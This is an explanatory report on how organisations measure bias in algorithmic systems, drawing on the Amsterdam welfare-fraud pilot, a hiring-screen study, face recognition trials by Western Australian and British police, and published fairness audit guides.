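From 2021, the city of Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud. The model, Smart Check, scored applications for social assistance and flagged those that seemed to need investigation, which an employee then checked. The model used 15 data points and learned from historical data, according to the city's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, by a technology commentator, adds that none of the 15 was a sensitive trait and that the city consulted stakeholders. It also says the city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect.

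The first version still showed bias in testing, wrongly flagging migrants and men too often. The city responded by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others when the model was trained. It then analysed the revised model for bias by traits such as age, country of birth and nationality. Its register entry listed the results among the advantages of the new approach.

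The city next tried Smart Check on live applications. The bias had changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported in a 2025 investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center, that the city found the system neither fair nor effective. The city scrapped it because of the remaining biases, including the one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the project.

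The reversal may have happened because the reweighting overcorrected. The pilot's applicants may also have differed from those in the historical data, so that a correction that balanced errors for past applicants did not balance them for new ones. If the historical data covered mainly applicants whom staff had chosen to investigate, it would also have been a poor guide to everyone else. An auditor who checked only whether the pilot still disadvantaged migrants and men would have concluded that the reweighting had worked.

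The pilot shows that a careful organisation can reduce a gap in testing and find a different one in use. Because the city ran a pilot, it found the new gap before making the model a permanent part of its welfare system. The Digital Speaker concludes more broadly that the project proved algorithms can discriminate faster and with greater confidence. One failed pilot is weak evidence for such a general claim, and employees who choose cases without a model also investigate honest applicants.

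### One supplier, 1,746 jobs

Smart Check made one kind of decision for one city, but when a supplier serves many customers, an average over all of them can hide bias in the decisions of a few. The Stanford-led study *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.2 million job applications that 3.4 million people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One company, pymetrics, screened all the applications and provided the data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit or veto the research.

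Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model therefore predicted resemblance to existing staff, as a proxy for being good at the job. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. Employers usually rejected the rest because they received an average of 2,404 applications per position and had no time to read them all.

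Bommasani and colleagues compared the groups using the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact if the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio was 0.90, so the supplier as a whole passed, as its own researchers had reported.

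The same rule gave a different result when the researchers applied it to each position separately, with a correction for running so many tests.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Applicants who applied to at least one such position | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Applications that went to such positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if these positions had treated the group like the most-selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

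Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the difference to Dunham (2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*) with a hypothetical model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the results might look like this.

| Job | Recommended in A | Recommended in B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
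| Warehouse | 500 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 | 0.71 for A |
| Finance | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.67 for B |
| Both | 1,100 of 2,000 | 1,100 of 2,000 | 1 |

Both jobs fail the rule, but their combined total is equal. In the real data, the many jobs with small gaps probably diluted the few with large ones. Large advantages for Black applicants in some jobs do not seem to have cancelled out the disadvantages in others, since White applicants faced adverse impact in only 0.5% of positions. Grouping jobs by occupation did little to reveal the problem. For computing and mathematical jobs together, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just enough to pass, although 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact.

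About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated it. They therefore expect their results to understate the total adverse impact. That is probably true of the number of people affected, but the selection rates could be too high or too low if applicants who withhold their race differ from those who state it.

A bigger limitation is that the four-fifths rule compares selection rates, not error rates. The data do not show which applicants would have done the job well, and Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict performance. The study establishes that the models selected groups at unequal rates in particular jobs, but not how many rejections were mistakes. To defend a gap as a real difference in suitability, an employer would need evidence that the games measure suitability.

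The researchers also asked whether the same individuals were rejected repeatedly, which a comparison of groups can miss. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation from any. Some of this would happen by chance, so the researchers calculated how often ten different applicants, each applying to one of the same positions, would all be rejected, and found that the actual rate was higher. They found no such excess in data from an earlier experiment, in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Similar models at many employers can keep the same person out of work, whereas a biased model at a single employer harms only the people who apply there.

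### Nine wrong alerts among 1.38 million faces

Between 22 June and 31 October 2026, police in Western Australia scanned people's faces in public places and compared them with an alert list of wanted or missing people, registered sex offenders and others. The Japanese company NEC supplied the system, according to *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans* (McConvey, 2026). The final figures below come from the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. For the first three months, the numbers of alerts and arrests come from RTRFM's *WA Facial Recognition Trial Raises Ethical Questions* (2026), and the numbers of scans and wrong alerts come from CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026).

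| | First three months | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 905,117 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Wrong alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Arrests | 79 | 122 |
| Wrong alerts as a share of faces | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Wrong alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |

The police gave the error rate as 0.00065%, which is close to the false positive rate because almost nobody who walked past was on the list. It measures how likely a passer-by is to trigger a wrong alert. An officer deciding whether to trust an alert needs the other figure, 3.1%. The campaign group Civil Liberties Australia proposed a third measure, the share of arrested people whom courts do not convict, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). That would test the strength of the police's cases more than the accuracy of the matches, because a system can correctly recognise someone whom a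 court later acquits.

None of these figures shows which groups the errors affected. Suppose 5% of the people scanned belonged to one group, and six of the nine wrong alerts were for members of that group.

| | Faces scanned | Wrong alerts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 69,044 | 6 | 0.0087% |
| Everyone else | 1,311,838 | 3 | 0.00023% |
| Total | 1,380,882 | 9 | 0.00065% |

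In this invented split, members of the group would be 38 times as likely as other people to set off a wrong alert, and the overall rate would be exactly the one the police published. CaraComp, which sells face recognition software, cites a Yahoo News Australia report that police linked the first eight wrong alerts to darker skin, poor lighting and low-quality photographs on the alert list. This account is second-hand, and it is unclear how many of the eight involved darker skin.

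Before the trial, the Western Australia Police Force promised in its *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) to analyse false alerts for demographic patterns and to monitor the alert list, alerts, arrests and complaints by ethnicity. However, the published results give no breakdown by ethnicity, sex or age, and the evaluation after the trial is internal.

Breaking down nine errors by group would reveal only a very large gap. If a group made up 5% of the people scanned and faced the same risk as everyone else, the chance that none of the nine wrong alerts involved that group would be 63%. If its members faced twice the risk, the chance would still be 41%. At ten times the risk, it would be 2%. So finding no errors in the group would be fairly good evidence against a tenfold gap but almost none against a twofold one.

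There is also no record of how many people from each group walked past the cameras, because the system protected privacy by pixelating and deleting the faces of people who did not match. Without that count, the police could work out what share of each group's alerts were wrong, but not each group's false positive rate. They also can't count the people on the list whom the cameras missed, since the system doesn't record misses.

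The assessment acknowledges that some groups may be overrepresented on the alert list. Because false matches occur mostly within a group, an innocent member of an overrepresented group is more likely to set off an alert, even if the algorithm is equally accurate in every comparison.

Bot Mutiny, relaying the Guardian, reports that nobody was arrested because of a wrong alert, but that officers questioned someone each time. Adam Andreotta, an AI ethics researcher at Curtin University whom RTRFM interviewed, argues that success should be measured by how well innocent people are protected when the system is wrong. Nine short conversations in five months is a small harm by most standards, but the harm would be greater if a permanent system repeatedly stopped members of the same group.

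### Why earlier tests had looked better

In Amsterdam, at pymetrics and in Western Australia, checks for bias had given encouraging results before the systems were used on real people. Bommasani and colleagues note that pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it made, and that outside researchers funded by pymetrics had inspected seven of the models and confirmed that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The applicants for a particular job may differ from the people whose data a supplier uses to check the model. The earlier pooled analysis had a different weakness, because it averaged over jobs that employers fill separately.

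The Western Australian police cite tests by NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory as evidence of "minimal demographic variation in controlled environments". Those results apply only to the thresholds tested. The British laboratory found no significant differences between groups in the system used by London's Metropolitan Police at a threshold of 0.6 or above, but the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy points out that the force ran its ten trial deployments between 2016 and 2019 at 0.55. At that setting, the laboratory's results imply that the system performs worse for Black people than for white people. The Western Australian police call their own threshold conservative but do not give the number.

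The health algorithm would have passed any test that used the label it was trained to predict, however many patients the test included. Tests of face recognition do not have this problem, because testers don't need a proxy for whether two photographs show the same person.

A gap is much harder to explain from records of use than from tests. An auditor cannot, for example, separate the effect of skin tone from that of bad lighting using nine wrong alerts. In the hiring data, an adverse ratio might come from the games, from the employees a client chose as examples or from who applied.

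When an organisation keeps a system's inputs, an auditor can combine the two methods by rerunning the system on real people's data. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score 939 of its past applicants with 495 of its models, as if each person had applied everywhere. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so nobody was unsuitable for every job. But when the researchers limited each person to jobs that similar applicants had sought, people needed to apply to 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

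An experiment like this needs the supplier's cooperation, which few outsiders get. Amsterdam was also unusually open, and released several versions of Smart Check with data on how it had assessed real applicants. Published audits therefore come disproportionately from organisations willing to share their records, and don't show how common such gaps are at other organisations.

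## A case in detail: face searches by British police

When British police have a picture of a suspect but no name, they can compare it with about 19 million custody photographs. In December 2025 the government published an independent test of the system they use, and reporters obtained internal documents on how police chiefs had reacted when they first heard the results, more than a year earlier. The test and the documents give an unusually full account of what an organisation did after learning that its system's errors mainly affected particular groups.

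### How a search works

The government's *Summary* (2025) of the test describes how these searches work. An investigator takes an image from a security camera, phone, doorbell or social media account and sends it to a trained operator, who searches the Police National Database. An algorithm from the German company Cognitec scores how closely the face resembles each custody photograph and returns a list of those above a threshold. The operator compares the faces by eye and passes any apparent match to the investigating officer, who checks it again and must look for other evidence before acting. Police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

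If the person in the image is in the database, the right photograph should be on the list. If not, every candidate is wrong. A wrong candidate harms someone the police once photographed and may now suspect of a crime, not the person in the image, who is often the real culprit. The two people usually belong to the same group.

### The laboratory's results

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports on searches for 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. The database had equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups. The researchers ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph they had left out. The second column below shows how often the first set of searches found the right person. The other columns show how often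 the second set returned at least one wrong candidate.

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong candidate, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

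The press quoted figures from the row for a threshold of 0.80. At that threshold, the rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so nearly all the false matches counted in the figure for Black people came from searches for Black women. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

At 0.80 the rate for Black people is about 140 times the rate for white people, but this ratio is very uncertain. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, as expected if a single white volunteer produced all the false matches. The gap itself is not in doubt, because the rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, and even a low estimate of that rate is far above the rate for white women.

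Lowering the threshold reduces the ratio between the groups' false-match rates but increases the difference in percentage points. At 0.70, Black people's rate is only 4.4 times white people's, but the difference has grown from about 5 percentage points to 39. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false matches but makes the rate of misses differ by group. At that setting, the algorithm failed to return the right person in 13% of searches for Black volunteers, 9% for white volunteers and 2% for Asian volunteers.

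### Which threshold the police use

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, refused to tell reporters the threshold. But the government's *Summary* reports that, at the police's setting, the algorithm returned the true match in over 99% of searches when the database contained one. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of 0.80 and below reach 99%. So the police's setting was probably no stricter than the one behind the published figures, and it may have been looser, which would have produced more wrong candidates for every group.

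The government says the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances". These presumably include searches for people who are not in the database, which may be common, since the police search because they don't know who the person is. If half of all searches were for people in the database, a list returned for a white person at a threshold of 0.70 would include the right photograph about 90% of the time, compared with 58% for a Black woman. An officer would therefore be wrong to trust both lists equally.

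None of these rates carries over directly to real searches. The police database is about a hundred times as large as the test database, which gives every search more chances of a false match. It also has a different make-up. White men account for 69% of the arrests in the figures the laboratory used, but only a sixth of the test database, so a white man probably has many more lookalikes in the real database than in the test one. This would raise the false positive rate for white men and reduce the ratio between groups.

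The laboratory also estimated who would be at the top of the list if the police searched for people in the same proportions as they arrest them. The estimates below use a threshold of 0.70 and cover searches for people who are not in the database, so all the candidates are innocent.

| Group | Share of searches | Share of top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
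| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Some of this is due to the artificially balanced database. Even with no threshold, white men would make up only 47% of top candidates. The National Physical Laboratory concludes that the mix of people the police search for can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias. That is true of the total number of wrong candidates from each group, but searching mostly for white men does not make a Black woman in the database any less likely to be returned as a wrong candidate.

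### A higher threshold, soon reversed

According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered forces to use a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The following month it reversed the order, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 fewer would produce a possible match.

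This is the strongest part of the police's case, but a possible match may be wrong. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced the share of true matches found by only 1.6 percentage points. If real images were as good as the laboratory's, lost true matches could not explain a fall of three quarters. Either most of the lost candidates were wrong, or true matches score much lower when the image comes from a dark street rather than a volunteer's selfie.

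The second explanation is plausible for at least some searches. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2* reports that Scottish reviewers found a "sizeable portion" of images collected between 2019 and 2024 unusable for this purpose.

The police could have settled the question by taking a sample of searches, listing the candidates who appeared only at the lower threshold, and counting how many were the right person. If very few were, the lower threshold was wasting officers' time as well as exposing innocent people to suspicion. If many were, the higher threshold would have let serious offenders go unidentified, and their future victims would also include Black and Asian people. The council's documents describe a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", but the published accounts give no such count. Pete Fussey, a former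 independent reviewer of the London police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. Catching a rapist is more than a convenience, but his remark seems fair as a criticism of the evidence the chiefs relied on.

The public learned of the bias only when the government published the test on 4 December 2025. The next day, a deputy commissioner at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, said that the office had found out only the week before (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). She called this disappointing because the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies about how they used data.

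Essex Police was more cautious with live face recognition, the kind of system that police in Western Australia tried. It paused deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), and the regulator was still working with the force on those risks in March 2026. The two decisions are only partly comparable because Essex paused one tool in one county, while the chiefs' council was deciding for every force that searches the national database.

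### What the human checks catch

The police's other main argument is that people make the decisions. An operator and an investigating officer both look at the faces, and neither may treat a match as evidence. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the database, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw.

This is weak evidence that the checks work. Nobody knows how many innocent people the police questioned after a wrong match, and someone who is questioned may never learn that a face search was the reason. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design", DIGIT reported. A wrong candidate may also look convincing to the person checking, because the algorithm picked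 that candidate out of millions of photographs for resembling the suspect.

On 8 January 2026, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary committed 100 miles away. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*, from the barristers handling his claim for damages, attributes the arrest to a false match. The police held him for nearly ten hours, according to Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error*. He had offered them evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that his photograph was in the database only because the police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out, and that they have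 now photographed him again.

The arrest shows that an innocent person can be arrested despite both human checks, but not that the algorithm's bias was the cause, because an unbiased algorithm would also produce some wrong matches for Asian men. Finding out whether wrongful arrests fall disproportionately on some groups would require a record of every search, including each candidate's group, what the officers did next and whether they had the right person.

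The police do not seem to keep such records consistently. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) summarises a November 2026 report on these searches by His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces. The inspectorate found that officers do not always log their use of the system. It also counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The figure in the chiefs' documents is 56%, but the two figures may not cover the same searches, and neither shows how many matches were right.

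The inspectors also found that the human checks were less reliable than the police had suggested. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, says some investigators didn't know that the results were intelligence rather than evidence. Some made too few further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users also searched with blurred images and images containing several faces. The inspectors found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which exposes people who should not be in the database to false matches.

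A year earlier, the same inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. The two positions are compatible if the checks improve, but without better checks, more searches will produce more wrong suspects.

### A replacement algorithm and a new law

The case is weak evidence about the best face recognition now on sale. The laboratory tested a version of Cognitec's software released in 2020, which the company has updated several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The same laboratory had earlier tested an NEC algorithm and found no variation between groups in searches of this kind, according to the police's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*.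 NIST also found that some algorithms had no detectable gap. The bias in the police database therefore came at least partly from the choice of product and threshold.

The Home Office has bought a replacement from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and photographs. At any threshold from 3052 to 3981 (Idemia uses a different scale), the algorithm found the right person every time and never returned a wrong candidate, so there was no gap between groups. At a threshold below this range, wrong candidates were more common for people in their twenties than for people over 41. At one above it, the algorithm missed 10% of true matches for Black women and 5% for Black men.

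The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the new algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The test doesn't support a claim that strong. It included 60 Black women, and even if 5% of Black women were prone to false matches at the chosen threshold, a sample of that size would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The test also used good photographs, and the range of thresholds with no errors might shrink or disappear in a database a hundred times as large. The new algorithm is still very likely a large improvement, since the old one made at least one kind of error at every threshold on the same photographs.

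The government's *Summary* (2025) of this second test promises to monitor the new service's accuracy and fairness in use, and says that the police can change the settings if necessary. This is less reassuring because the chiefs have already changed a setting back when forces wanted more leads. The Home Office had planned an operational test for early 2026, but forces cannot adopt the algorithm until 2027.

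The government also plans a law requiring independent tests for bias by age, sex and race in any technology the police use. A new watchdog would oversee them, and in extreme cases it could ask a court to stop a force from using a system. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asks who will decide whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November 2026.

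## Interviews and decision guides: how organisations choose which errors and groups to check

British police chiefs had to decide how much bias to accept while forces were already complaining about lost leads. An organisation can make the same decision before it switches a system on, when fewer people have a stake in the answer. The choice has four steps:

1. Establish what staff will do when the system flags or selects someone.
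2. Work out whom each kind of error harms, and how badly.
3. List the groups that the system could plausibly serve worse.
4. Decide how large a gap between groups would prompt action.

Organisations first identify what action a score leads to, because similar scores can call for different checks. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) compare several hospital models in *KAISEN*. If a high score gets a patient extra visits after discharge, they would check for missed cases. If doctors read the number itself, as they do with models that predict death in intensive care, they would check calibration. A doctor who tells a family that a patient has a 60% chance of dying, when the true figure is 30%, misleads them regardless of the threshold used to label patients as high risk.

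### A sepsis alert, a fraud check and a hiring screen

| | Sepsis alert | Fraud check | Hiring screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff do | Examine the patient and perhaps start antibiotics | Investigate the claim and perhaps hold back payment | Consider the applicant or send a rejection |
| Harm from a false positive | Needless tests, and staff who learn to ignore alerts | An honest person faces an accusation | The employer spends time on an unsuitable applicant |
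| Harm from a false negative | The patient may die | The agency or insurer loses money | A suitable applicant loses the chance of a job |
| What to compare first | Missed cases | False accusations | Selection rates, because nobody knows who was suitable |

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Roy and colleagues cite a finding that in septic shock, each hour's delay in effective treatment is associated with a fall in survival of about 7.6%. They recommend comparing the share of septic patients the system misses in each group at a fixed alarm rate, because any system can miss fewer patients by raising more alarms. Newborns are an obvious group to check, since developers train these models mostly on adults, whose normal vital signs differ sharply from those of newborns.

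The last step is the hardest. Suppose a hospital can respond to 1,000 alerts a year and is comparing two models that would each produce that many (the numbers are invented).

| | Misses in A, of 400 septic patients | Misses in B, of 100 septic patients | Total misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 (15%) | 40 (40%) | 100 |
| Model 2 | 88 (22%) | 24 (24%) | 112 |

Model 2 nearly closes the gap and finds 16 more septic patients in B, but it misses 28 more in A. A rule that the gap must stay below 10 points would require the hospital to choose Model 2, so the hospital should know before adopting such a rule that it could lead to more septic patients being missed overall.

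It should also pick a gap that it can detect. Roy and colleagues calculate the smallest gap that an audit has an 80% chance of finding as roughly:

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is an assumed rate, which Roy and colleagues set at 30%, and n is the number of people with the outcome in the smallest group. With 100 septic patients in that group, the audit could reliably detect a gap of about 18 percentage points. To detect a gap of 5 points, it would need about 1,300 septic patients, which would take more than four years to collect at 25 a month. Roy and colleagues ran their audits only on simulated patients, but the same arithmetic applies to real ones.

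In a fraud check, the main error to look for is honest people coming under suspicion. The groups to check depend on local history. Amsterdam had reason to look at nationality and sex. *Dealing with High Impact AI* (O'Neil, 2023) mentions a class action alleging that fraud detection at State Farm, an American insurer, discriminated against Black policyholders.

An agency also has to choose a denominator. In *Bias and Fairness*, Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani show how much this choice can matter, using a deliberately exaggerated example about prison that applies equally well to fraud.

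| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Jailed | 100 | 300 |
| Jailed wrongly | 10 | 30 |
| Innocent people, jailed or not | 10 | 2,730 |
| Wrongly jailed, as a share of the group | 1% | 1% |
| Wrongly jailed, as a share of those jailed | 10% | 10% |
| Wrongly jailed, as a share of the innocent | 100% | 1.1% |

Only the last row, the false positive rate, shows that every innocent person in A went to jail. It is also the hardest to calculate, because an agency seldom knows how many of the people it never investigated were honest. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that where this number is uncertain, dividing the number of false positives by the size of the group may be more practical. This is a reasonable fallback, but in their own example it would not have shown the problem.

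In a hiring screen, the error that most harms applicants is rejecting someone who would have done the job well, but employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have done. They know whom they selected, so they tend to compare selection rates between groups. The American four-fifths rule also gives them a ready-made limit for the gap, but that limit is not settled. Schwartz and colleagues explain in NIST's *Managing Bias in AI* (2022) that federal appeals courts disagree about whether someone alleging discrimination must show that a gap is large enough to matter in practice as well as statistically significant.

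A limit on the ratio of selection rates can also allow a screen that affects many people and reject one that affects few. If a screen selects 60% of one group and 50% of another, the ratio is 0.83 and the employer passes, although the second group loses 100 places per 1,000 applicants. If it selects 6% and 4.5%, the ratio is 0.75 and the employer fails, although the second group loses only 15 places per 1,000 applicants.

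### Three published guides

Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani also designed the "fairness tree", a diagram for choosing a measure of error based on a programme's purpose. It accompanies Aequitas, a free audit toolkit released in May 2018 (*Aequitas*, 2018). The toolkit's web version makes six comparisons, according to Wenink in *Aequitas*. Two concern how many people the system selects from each group, and four concern error rates.

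The tree's main question is whether the programme punishes people or helps them. If it punishes them, such as by refusing bail, the user should look at false positives. If it helps them, such as with food subsidies, the user should look at false negatives. Programmes that can help only a few of those in need are a special case. Suppose 1,000 families in each of groups A and B need a subsidy, and the programme reaches 20 in A and 40 in B. The false negative rates are 98% and 96%, which look almost the same, but a needy family in B is twice as likely to get help. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the shares reached, 2% and 4%. They add that those running a programme may want to go beyond equal shares where past injustice has left one group in greater need.

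The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, instead starts by asking "For whom could this fail?" Her audits use an "ethical matrix", a table with a row for each group the system affects and a column for each concern. *Algorithmic Stakeholders* gives the example of a hiring algorithm, where older applicants, veterans and disabled applicants should each have their own row because their concerns differ. The participants, ideally including representatives of each group, consider how likely the problem in each cell is and how bad it would be. For an insurer's fraud check, part of the matrix might look like this (the entries are invented).

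| | Wrong accusation | Late payment | Undetected fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | Serious | Serious | Minor |
| Honest claimants with limited English | Serious, and harder to contest | Serious | Minor |
| Other policyholders | Minor | Minor | Moderate, through higher premiums |
| The insurer | Moderate, through lawsuits | Minor | Serious |

O'Neil admits that the entries are subjective and will vary with who takes part. The organisation tracks the most serious concerns while the system runs, using what she calls dials in a cockpit, each with a "redline" that marks an unacceptable value.

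NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, calls the corresponding stage "map". The organisation documents the system's purpose and setting, the harm its errors could do, and the likelihood and size of its effects on groups and communities. It then decides whether to go ahead. The companion guide, NIST's *Map*, advises organisations to consider non-AI alternatives, set a maximum risk above which they will not use the system, and consider dropping a project if its risks are too hard to map. NIST is revising the framework and will update the companion guide afterwards.

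The guides conflict, but they also partly complement each other. NIST's advice helps organisations decide whether to use a system, O'Neil's helps them find the people it could harm, and the fairness tree helps them choose a measure.

One disagreement between O'Neil's process and the Aequitas measures is over gaps that a valid factor explains. O'Neil allows the parties to account for such a factor before judging a system. In her hypothetical example, a lender's interest rates differ by less than one percentage point between racial groups once borrowers' credit scores are taken into account. The Aequitas measures compare whole groups without this adjustment. Suppose a lender refuses 20% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 30% in group B, but people with the same credit score fare equally in both groups. O'Neil's process could find the lender fair if the parties accept the score as a valid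 factor, whereas the fairness tree would lead to a measure on which B's refusal rate is 1.5 times A's. However, if credit scores underrate people in B, adjusting for them hides the problem.

The fairness tree and Roy and colleagues also differ on which measure to check for predictions of death in intensive care. More intensive treatment is a form of help, so following the tree leads to checking false negatives. Roy and colleagues choose calibration, partly because a false positive can also do harm, for example by prompting a conversation about the end of life too early. Their advice seems better here, because the tree's distinction between punishing and helping does not fit a prediction that can lead to either more treatment or less.

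The three guides are weakest on how large a gap between groups is too large, and none of them gives a number. NIST leaves risk tolerance to the organisation. The California State Assembly's *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides for a legislative committee, includes a flowchart of O'Neil's method with a step for deciding whether differences between groups are "big", but a footnote leaves the definition of "big" to a separate process. In the one real case in the slides, Meta accepted targets that tighten over time under an independent monitor when it settled a US government lawsuit over how it displayed housing adverts by race and sex.

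O'Neil imagines that IBM, Microsoft and Amazon would have found the faults in their face analysis products themselves if they had filled in a matrix first. They might have, but only if someone had thought to include a separate row for darker-skinned women.

### How product teams choose

Interviews show how far practice is from these guides. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 people working on similar products. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, worked with 33 people from ten teams at three technology companies. They interviewed product managers, then led workshops where teams planned a disaggregated evaluation, following a process from *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas,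 Guo and colleagues, 2021). Seven of the ten teams finished the workshops.

Some teams chose their measure of error easily because their field already had a standard one, such as the word error rate in speech recognition. Most teams had no such standard, and their disputes about measures were often disputes about what the system was for. One team was building fraud detection for money-transfer companies. The people responsible for catching fraud wanted the model to be as strict as possible, while the business side didn't want it to flag almost every client. A team member said that it nearly came to "a literal fight". The team eventually "gave in to the commercial point of view", and its manager explained that the customer, here the money-transfer company, defines the best metric. The people whose transfers might be wrongly flagged had no say, although the company's interest in flagging fewer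 clients partly matched theirs.

When Madaio and colleagues asked teams which groups to check first, they heard four kinds of reason:

- how severe the harm seemed
- how easily the team could collect data or fix the problem
- how bad the publicity would be
- which customers and markets mattered most to the business

Some participants wanted to rank harms by severity multiplied by the number of people affected, rather than by severity alone. If a team scores a serious harm to 1% of users as 10 and a minor harm to 30% of users as 2, the products are 0.1 and 0.6, so the minor harm comes first. This may be right for reducing total harm, but it works against small groups, which is the problem disaggregated evaluations are meant to find.

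Choosing groups by how easily a team can improve performance for them can be just as misleading. One participant mentioned British English as a dialect for which the team could improve performance quickly, then recognised that its speakers are hardly a marginalised group. Choosing by publicity favours people who can make a complaint go viral. Choosing by market priorities favours rich countries, since companies often launch in English first and add languages in tiers according to the business opportunity.

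The available data limits which groups an organisation can check. Several teams considered asking colleagues for personal details and writing samples because company privacy rules kept them from collecting such data from users. A participant pointed out that this data would come from "people who type like us, talk like us". The law can also restrict collection. Holstein and colleagues report that companies serving American schools typically may not collect pupils' demographic details.

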